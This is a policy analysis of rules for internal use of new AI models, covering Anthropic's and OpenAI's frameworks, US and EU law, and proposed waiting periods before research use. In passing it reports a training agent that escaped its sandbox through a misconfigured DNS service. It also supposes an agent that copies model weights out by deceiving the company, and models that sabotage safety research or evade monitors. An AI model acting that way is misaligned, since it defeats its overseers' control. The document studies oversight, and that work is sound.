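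Anthropic's policy also calls for a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor has adopted a significantly better one and could do the same at similar or lower cost. Anthropic need not delay a model while it does so. A well-documented OpenAI rule requiring tests before internal use could plausibly qualify as such a safeguard.

### The dispute over 24 February

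Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic published its first Risk Report and gave staff access to Mythos Preview. The report did not cover the new model. Anthropic disclosed the access date in April, in the model's system card, and some readers asked whether the company had chosen the timing deliberately.

At the time, the policy required a Risk Report to cover internal models that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Critics think the report should have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen such a large jump in ability during training that it introduced a new check, so it had reason to expect greater risk before it opened access. In their view, the timing let the company publish a risk report that didn't mention the model that worried it most.

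Others see a coincidence. A jump in ability is not the same as a finding of significantly greater risk, and Anthropic may not have reached such a finding on the first day. The day's check had just ended with a recommendation to go ahead. If the company had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could have opened access on 25 February instead of drawing attention to the question by opening it on the same day.

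Anthropic has not given the times of day at which it published the report and opened access. If the report came first, the model was not yet in internal use when the report appeared. If access came first, whether Anthropic broke the rule depends on whether it had already determined that the model posed significant additional risk. The public evidence does not establish a breach in either case, but it shows how much the rule depended on a judgement that only Anthropic could make.

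It is also unclear whether internal use would have broken the old policy. If the check took up the 24 hours before access opened, it began on 23 February, when version 2.2 still applied. That version required a detailed case for any model able to fully automate entry-level AI research, explaining the risks from misalignment and how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic had struggled to rule out this capability for Opus 4.6 and would have faced a harder judgement about the much stronger Mythos Preview. The new policy made that judgement less urgent, which explains the suspicion about its timing. But Anthropic probably began a complete rewrite of the policy well before it had a usable checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the date alone is weak evidence of motive.

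When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published an analysis of this kind for Mythos Preview in April, about six weeks after staff gained access, so the public assessment came too late for the decision on internal use.

Version 3.4 would make a similar omission easier to defend. A Risk Report can now describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a report published on 24 February could stop at 25 January and leave out Mythos Preview without dispute. That would make the separate 30-day deadline for analysing a significantly riskier model more important. If Anthropic had determined on 24 February that Mythos Preview was significantly riskier, its analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before the public announcement.

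### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of severe threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. The Critical rule therefore applies to internal use even if OpenAI plans no release.

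The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, argues that the new version was much better than the old one because it gave prominence to the risk of misaligned models in internal use. But it says the framework is not "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A safety team could therefore satisfy such a rule with a weak safeguard.

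A rule that applies only once a model is found dangerous gives no protection before then. Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level when OpenAI placed it there for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had already tightened security on preliminary evidence, but it did so after the Hugging Face break-in, which was carried out mostly by a different research model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do.

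#### Tests before ordinary staff use

The November account starts from a change in how staff use a model, which is easier to recognise. During research, they use it in isolated environments. They then begin using it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's chat system, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before a model moves from one stage to the next. Before ordinary staff use, the company tests the model for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays recorded Codex work to see how the model tends to behave. The model gets the same protections against cyber and biological misuse as a public model. Staff who use Codex are generally expected to keep an automated reviewer switched on.

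Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's requires some tests before internal use. The requirement could still be stronger, because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision but does not always have to. Outsiders also need to know what test result would keep a model from staff, and whether OpenAI has ever refused internal use.

Research use comes before the safety check for internal deployment, and it can involve agents on a very large scale. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. A company could use a new model for months of AI research in isolated environments without reaching the stage OpenAI calls internal deployment. Isolation reduces the danger to other systems but does less to prevent the model from producing flawed research that affects its successor.

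Practice can also differ from a written procedure. OpenAI's procedure for serious breaches gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

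OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers. The November account describes a faster response, in which detecting internet access automatically stops the work. A separate control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Anyone judging a check at OpenAI should ask for recent drill results as well as the written procedure.

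#### The framework for legal compliance

OpenAI has another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. It covers public models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight. If OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, it may approve a model for further development and internal use. It must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

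That last requirement would be useful in any recommendation to an approver. For example, if a team clears a model partly because it is poor at keeping secrets, a higher secrecy score on a later checkpoint should reopen the decision.

OpenAI's framework divides loss of control into three tiers. At the second tier, a model can do complex work about as well as an expert and reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the framework, like Anthropic's policy, is a poor guide to everyday agent failures.

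### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published one by December 2025. This section describes the versions in METR's survey, and the companies may have revised them since.

| Company | Framework | Risks covered | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
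|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | No |

A condition for halting development can protect staff as well as the public, because it can apply to a model that the company never releases. But it takes effect only once the company knows that a model is too dangerous, and it doesn't require anyone to check for danger before staff start using the model.

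Google DeepMind's framework covers the two risks most closely tied to internal use, automated AI research and misalignment. When the company published version 3.0 in September 2025, it said it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research. This comes closer to requiring a check before internal use than anything in Anthropic's policy, but it applies only if the company first finds that a model has reached a threshold.

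Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Its thresholds concern cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that secretly sabotaged Meta's own safety research might not cross any of them.

xAI describes its framework as setting out thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which gives outsiders little to hold it to. That fits its answer to the Future of Life Institute in 2025, when it reported no formal requirements for internal deployment.

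METR's list included no Chinese developers. Zhipu AI reported stronger monitoring than xAI in the same survey, but it has no published framework, so it could stop that monitoring without breaking any of its own public rules.

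## What the law requires before internal use

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to finish a specific safety test or wait a set time before its staff use a new model. The relevant laws mostly require a company to write down how it manages the risks, follow what it wrote, and report some of the results to a government office. A company's promises can therefore become legally binding, but the company decides how much to promise.

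| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Covers internal use? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but untested |
| What the company must assess | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk, throughout a model's life |
| Before use or after? | A review must be part of the decision on "extensive" use, but the company sets the details | Same as California | Depends on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
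| Regular reports | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Confidential summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Framework to the European Commission's AI Office, and a full report on each model that goes on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | At any stage of a model's life |
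| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

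The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish its report on a new model when staff start using it. But the company's published framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

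That wording implies a review before use, because a review cannot be part of a decision the company has already made. But the act does not specify how recent the assessment must be, whether it must cover the exact checkpoint staff will receive, or what result should prevent its release to them. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways.

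Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot use them to judge whether a check was adequate.

A company that fails to follow its own framework or to send a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, shows that only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the late amendments.

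The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company may therefore be free to skip a voluntary check that it never promised in its framework, but it could still break the law by claiming to have done it.

Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents can report dangers and violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. This protection probably covers the people who run a check before internal use, but probably not an engineer who notices that a new agent arrived without one. California's general whistleblower law still applies to that engineer.

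### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the whole text. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It therefore places no duties on companies in December 2026.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's law, including the phrase about extensive internal use, but is stricter in a few respects. A large developer must file a disclosure statement, with its owners and contact details, before it develops or operates a covered model in the state. It needs the state office's agreement to report less often than every three months. It must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days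 in California.

The act is weaker in that it has no whistleblower protections, as Kwon and Casper point out. Such protections matter for internal use because employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped a check.

### The European Union

Whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use depends on how regulators interpret it. The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use, but the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act. Under that recital, a model counts as being on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent combines a model with tools, permissions and connections to other software, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover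 most models in operational use inside a company.

The act exempts systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial AI.

Recital 97 also contains an exception that weakens Kwon and Casper's argument. The duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. A company could describe an agent that runs experiments on the next model as a purely internal process, but a regulator could reply that the next model is the company's product. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested.

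The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code agree to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, and to reassess it after changes such as giving the model more tools. They must also give regulators a detailed report on each model they place on the market.

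If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, that report should be ready before staff get access. If it does not, regulators mainly receive the company's framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. For models that stay inside a company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see only the framework. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97.

#### The guideline of 20 business days

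Under the Code's guideline, evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days. The guideline applies only to companies that have signed the Code, and it allows shorter evaluations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act but can show compliance in another way.

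The guideline of 20 business days covers how long evaluators have to work. It does not require staff to wait until they finish, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 30 business days before the public announcement. A company on that schedule could give evaluators the full 20 business days before release and still let staff use the model after one day.

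The evaluators' findings would then come in time to protect customers, but too late to inform the decision on internal use. To follow the guideline before internal use as well, the company would need to leave about four weeks between the end of training and that use, unless the evaluators could start on an earlier checkpoint.

### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three ways internal models could escape the oversight lawmakers intended. New York was still amending its law at the time, but most of their criticism also applies to the final text.

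First, the scope is unclear because neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. It could depend on the number of staff, the amount of computing or how much the company relies on the results. Giving a model to most of the staff would surely count, but a company could argue that a first stage with 50 people does not, even if each of them runs dozens of agents. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the act, but it is not required to review the meaning of "extensively".

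Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead depend on what a model does, such as accessing sensitive infrastructure or working with reduced safeguards. Regulators would struggle to verify this. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, but might not match the risk.

The second gap is that the rules require assessments at fixed points, while the company keeps changing the model. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different system, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. A company that makes a new checkpoint every five days would produce about 18 between quarterly summaries. The EU's Code ties its requirements to changes rather than dates, but the company still judges which changes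 are material.

Third, regulators know too little about internal models to ask the right questions. Customers, researchers and journalists reveal problems with public models, but internal models have no outside users. New York's register will list developers but not the models they use internally. Both states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results. Neither law sets up an independent way to verify those summaries, whereas nuclear regulators have inspectors on site.

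California chose this approach partly to learn more before setting firmer rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. They treat the level of detail in company frameworks as an open question, and want the state to become better at evaluation. The law already trusts companies to design their own practices for internal use, but much of the means to check their claims about it still has to be built.

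#### One report for all three laws

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a format for reports on internal use that would suit all three sets of rules. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, and use the report to argue that the model is safe to deploy. The company could usually limit its reporting to its most capable or riskiest internal model. Details about threats from its own employees would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

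This would help with the second gap, because a new model would trigger a report even if the next quarterly date was months away. It would help less with the third, since the company would still write the report and choose the evidence. The proposal would work best if the company finished the report before opening access. For a one-day check, the team would need to have most of the text written beforehand, then add the new results and explain any unexpected ones.

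### From Monday to Tuesday

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model on Monday 7 December 2026. On Tuesday it gives 3,000 staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin access to the model as an agent. The model exceeds every computing threshold, and the company has signed the EU's Code.

| Law | Required by Tuesday 8 December | Required only later |
|---|---|---|
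| California | A published framework, and any steps it sets out for a decision on extensive internal use | A summary at the next quarterly date, and a public report if the company releases the model |
| New York | Nothing | From 1 January, a disclosure statement, a framework and quarterly summaries |
| EU, if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | A risk assessment and a full report on the model | Updates after material changes |
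| EU, if it does not | A framework, and risk assessment at the points the company has set | A full report before release |

California's requirement depends on the company's own written framework. If the framework promises a test for catastrophic risk before more than 100 staff use a model, the company breaks the law by giving them access without that test. If it promises only a brief review of the latest available assessment, a manager can complete that review the evening before access opens. The second company complies with the law while taking less care, so companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague unless regulators or courts demand more detail.

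The state may also learn about the model late. If the company sent its last quarterly summary on 1 December, the next is due on 1 March, 83 days after staff got access. The Code's 20 business days, counted from Tuesday, would end on 4 January at the earliest.

Suppose the company finds on Thursday that an agent has copied the model's weights to an outside server, and nobody has been hurt. In California, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft might still qualify if the agent deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would then have until 25 December to report it. New York uses the same definition, but the deadline would be Sunday 13 December if its law were already in force. The EU's Code is better suited to this case because it requires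 companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Federal law does not fill these gaps. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, has not become law. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but Kwon and Casper found that its ban on deploying models that break the rules would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. A company could use a model that breaks the rules internally for years without triggering the ban. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a federal waiting period, but no federal law imposes one.

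Federal testing is voluntary and tied to release. In May 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that include evaluations before deployment (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). It had already renegotiated similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, the administration said it would ask leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release (Miami Herald, *US says it will speed development and use of AI*).

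The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to covering internal use. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it in September 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four commitments: internal controls that track dangerous abilities and test alignment, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. These controls could include a check before internal use, but the accord is self-regulation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US is keeping that approach for major developers.

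The companies have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors' work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If the company in the example had signed the accord, it could hire its auditor 23 days after its staff got the model and still meet the deadline.

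## Fixed waiting periods before a new model does AI research

No law or company framework yet sets a minimum time before staff can use a new model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a narrower limit as an experiment. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to help make future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days across the whole industry. Staff could still use the model for most other work from the first day.

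### What the two waits bar

Anthropic's commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". For 14 days after training one, the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", in the wording quoted by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Safety and security work can still use the model, and Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, not a permanent commitment, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Applied to everyday tasks, the wording seems to work like this:

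| Task for the new model in the first 14 days | Does the wait bar it? |
|---|---|
| Run experiments on a better training method | Yes |
| Write practice tasks to make the next model better at coding | Yes |
| Look for security flaws in Anthropic's own systems | No |
| Study whether another model has hidden goals | No |
| Analyse sales figures or draft a contract | Apparently not |
| Repair software that safety and capabilities teams share | Unclear |

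The last row matters because much of an AI company's engineering serves several purposes. Faster data storage, for example, helps the team that trains the next model as much as the team that tests it.

The wait therefore does not block large-scale internal use. Anthropic could run its 24-hour check, give the model to all its staff on the second day and still keep its promise. A model that carelessly deletes employees' work could do so throughout the two weeks. Because safety research is exempt, a company could also unknowingly hand that research to a scheming model, a danger Apollo Research described in 2025.

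The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. It also reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which is closer to a gate than to a fixed waiting period.

Amodei's proposed law would bar companies from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The period would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could increase it substantially. Amodei presents this as a way to draw a line across a wide range of activities, from using models to write code that filters training data, which AI companies have done for years, to a possible future in which a model builds its successor without any human understanding what it did.

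The proposal deals with testing separately. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training or internally deploying a new frontier model, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The government could also block an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Under such a law, a company would have to finish its risk assessment before staff used the model at all, and the 60-to-90-day wait would then apply only to capabilities research.

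### A rule that covers all internal use

Earlier in November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a stricter rule. A company could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until X calendar days after giving an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short code that identifies its exact weights. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models have faults that take longer to find, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents.

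With a ten-day wait, the rule would work as follows:

1. On 1 March, engineers save a checkpoint, calculate its hash and send the hash to the auditor.
2. The auditor records the date, and the company tests the checkpoint.
3. On 11 March, staff may start using that exact version.

#### What the hash proves

The auditor cannot recover the weights from a hash, so the company can file one without revealing secrets. Finding a second set of weights with the same hash is practically impossible, so the company cannot quietly replace the checkpoint with a later one and keep the original date.

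This works only if someone calculates the hash of the model that staff are using. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, writes that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system a company tested is the one it runs. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where outsiders can rebuild the software and compare each component's hash with the published one.

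A hash also cannot show how much a model has changed, because altering a single weight changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model would. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which gives the rounded version a different hash, so they would have to file the version they intend to use. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the model's instructions and tools, so the auditor would need another way to track them.

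#### Which models the rule covers

A family of models falls under annawang's rule once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Models below a minimum capability level are exempt. A company that wrongly claims an exemption would face a penalty.

The rule compares each new model with the last one to complete its waiting period, which prevents a company from avoiding the rule through small steps. Suppose "substantially" means 5% better on some agreed measure, and a company improves its model by 2% at a time. The third version is 6.1% better than the last model to complete its wait, so the rule applies. If the rule compared each version with the one before, it would never apply.

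#### Why training can continue

Under annawang's rule, further training of a checkpoint does not count as internal use. A ban on training the next checkpoint would give companies a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. It could also cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumed, because researchers would have improved their methods during the pause.

The exemption would let a company set the model real research problems as practice tasks, call the work training and keep the solutions. To close this loophole, the rule would have to bar staff from using anything the model produced in training until the wait ended.

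#### Emergencies

The auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident. A public body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. In annawang's example, a harmful model is already causing damage and the company has just trained a corrected model that could counter it. If the exception weren't limited to one checkpoint and one incident, a company could declare an emergency and keep using the model after the emergency was over.

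### What should start the clock

A company that saves a checkpoint every five days could file each one as soon as it was saved. Under a ten-day wait, staff would get the 1 March version on 11 March and the 6 March version on 16 March. They would receive updates as often as before, but each would be ten days old. The company would be testing two checkpoints at any time, or 18 if the wait were 90 days. Few companies could test 18 versions properly at once, so most versions would probably get little testing during the wait.

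Each possible starting point for the clock has a weakness that a company could exploit:

| The clock starts with | How a company could game it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The first checkpoint | File a weak early version and train the strong one while the clock runs | Restart the clock after a large gain in ability |
| The final checkpoint | Keep training indefinitely and let staff use "interim" versions | Bar use of interim versions too |
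| A sufficiently similar checkpoint | Choose a measure on which the two versions look alike | Let the auditor choose the measure |
| The hash of each checkpoint | File everything and test very little | Require test results for the version staff receive |
| Public release | Release the model to a handful of customers at a very high price | Define a minimum level of public access |

If a 60-day waiting period starts at the first checkpoint and training takes another 60 days, the wait ends on the day the final model is ready, so it doesn't delay the company. Nobody has tested the final model by then.

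Anthropic's wording, "after training", has the opposite problem. Read literally, it does not cover research use before training ends, but staff may use a model while training continues, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic presumably intends to cover that period too, and could make this clear by starting a separate waiting period for every version that staff can use.

A similarity rule can fail when small improvements add up. If each checkpoint is 2% better than the last and counts as similar to it, the twentieth checkpoint after the tested version is 49% better than that version. The auditor should therefore compare each new checkpoint with the one that completed testing.

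Of these starting points, a new checkpoint hash is the hardest to game, because the date does not depend on how the company describes its model. But even a small repair creates a new checkpoint and restarts the clock, so engineers who find a minor fault on day 59 of a 60-day wait may prefer to leave it in. An exception for small repairs would help, but someone would have to decide which repairs are small.

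Public release would work differently from the other starting points. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on an index of ability from late February to late September 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* favoured a similar order, with public release first, for models close to automating AI research. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so under Brinton's rule it could not use those models for research. A company in that position would have a strong reason to release a model before its filters were ready.

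### Why a 60-day wait does not cost 60 days

Research continues during the waiting period because staff still have the previous model. The company loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it.

Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days of research at the old pace. With the new model, it would have done the same work in 40 days, so the wait costs it 20 days. For a wait of W days and a model that makes research s times as fast:

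**Delay = W × (1 − 1/s)**

A 14-day wait causes about 4.7 days of delay. Over six generations of models, this adds up to 28 days, compared with 120 days for a 60-day wait.

A fixed waiting period delays research more as AI contributes more to it. If a new model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about five days. If the model doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the rate of the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

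Häggström calculates the effect of Anthropic's wait differently, multiplying six generations by 14 days to get a delay of 84 days. He states that this assumes no progress during the wait. If research continues at two thirds of its normal speed, the delay is only 28 days, which strengthens his complaint that 14 days is far too short.

The formula works as long as each wait ends before the company finishes the next model. The table below shows what happens when the company starts finishing models before the previous wait ends. It assumes that each model takes 120 days of research at the starting pace and makes research 1.5 times as fast once the company can use it.

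| Model | Ready with no wait | Ready with a 14-day wait | Ready with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 200 | Day 205 | Day 220 |
| Third | Day 253 | Day 263 | Day 293 |
| Fourth | Day 289 | Day 303 | Day 347 |
| Fifth | Day 313 | Day 331 | Day 384 |
| Sixth | Day 328 | Day 352 | Day 416 |
| Seventh | Day 339 | Day 367 | Day 439 |

The 14-day wait delays the seventh model by 28 days, as the formula predicts, but the 60-day wait delays it by 100 days instead of the predicted 120. From the fourth model on, the company finishes each model before the previous one's wait has ended. The delay keeps growing, but by less than 20 days per generation.

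A company that waits alone also falls behind its rivals. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and called even Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run "very substantial". In this example, a company that waited 60 days each time would end up more than three months behind an equal competitor that never waited, and one that waited 14 days would end up about a month behind. This largely explains why Anthropic adopted 14 days itself and wants a law for the rest. Häggström rejects this reasoning, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

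### What forecasters estimate

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect of both waits with a more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

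| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

The figures differ mainly because they are for different milestones. Superintelligence comes last, so more waits occur before it and their effects add up. The estimates for a 14-day wait rise from about 14 days to 28 and then 37. The longer waits are harder to compare because Lifland gives a range for 60 to 90 days, while Gould and Bostock's figure is for exactly 60.

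All of the estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so if it overstates how much AI speeds up research, every figure in the table is too high. Lifland's numbers are medians from wide distributions.

Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, and called this assumption generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use small improvements at once, and the real delay would be shorter. The 14-day estimates also depend on the wait continuing throughout the period of rapid progress, which a company running an experiment has not promised.

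Gould and Bostock say the delay is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as their 14-day wait but causes only 3.4 times the delay. The 120-day example above shows a similar pattern. In both cases, this is probably because new models begin to arrive before the longer wait ends.

Amodei argued in September that slowing AI by "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that a 60-day wait would not achieve this. Their results imply that each day of waiting delays AI by about 2.1 days. At that ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days, but the real figure is probably higher because longer waits seem to add less delay per day. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,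 2026) proposed a wait on that scale by having companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

The effect of a delay depends more on what a company delays than on the number of days. Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's modelling suggests that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run may use better methods.

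### Time to test and slower progress

annawang's rule gives people time to test a model, while Amodei's is meant to slow AI development. A single wait can do both, but a rule designed for one purpose may do little for the other.

A waiting period meant to allow time for testing has to cover every use in which an untested model could do harm, and it has to apply to the version staff will receive. One meant to slow AI progress needs to cover only capabilities research, but it must be long enough to slow that research noticeably, even if the tests finish in a day.

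In the 1.5-times example, annawang's initial ten-day wait would slow progress by only 3.3 days per generation. It would allow ten times as much testing time as Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview, enough for some of the long tasks that don't fit in a day. A 90-day ban on capabilities research would slow AI development by a month per generation in the same example, provided that each generation still took more than 90 days, but staff could use an untested model for everything else during the ban.

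With a fixed waiting period, testers gain nothing by finishing early, so they have no reason to cut a 14-hour test to 11 hours. But the period ends on the same date whatever they find. A company could combine a fixed minimum wait with pass criteria, so that research use begins only after the wait has ended and the model has passed.

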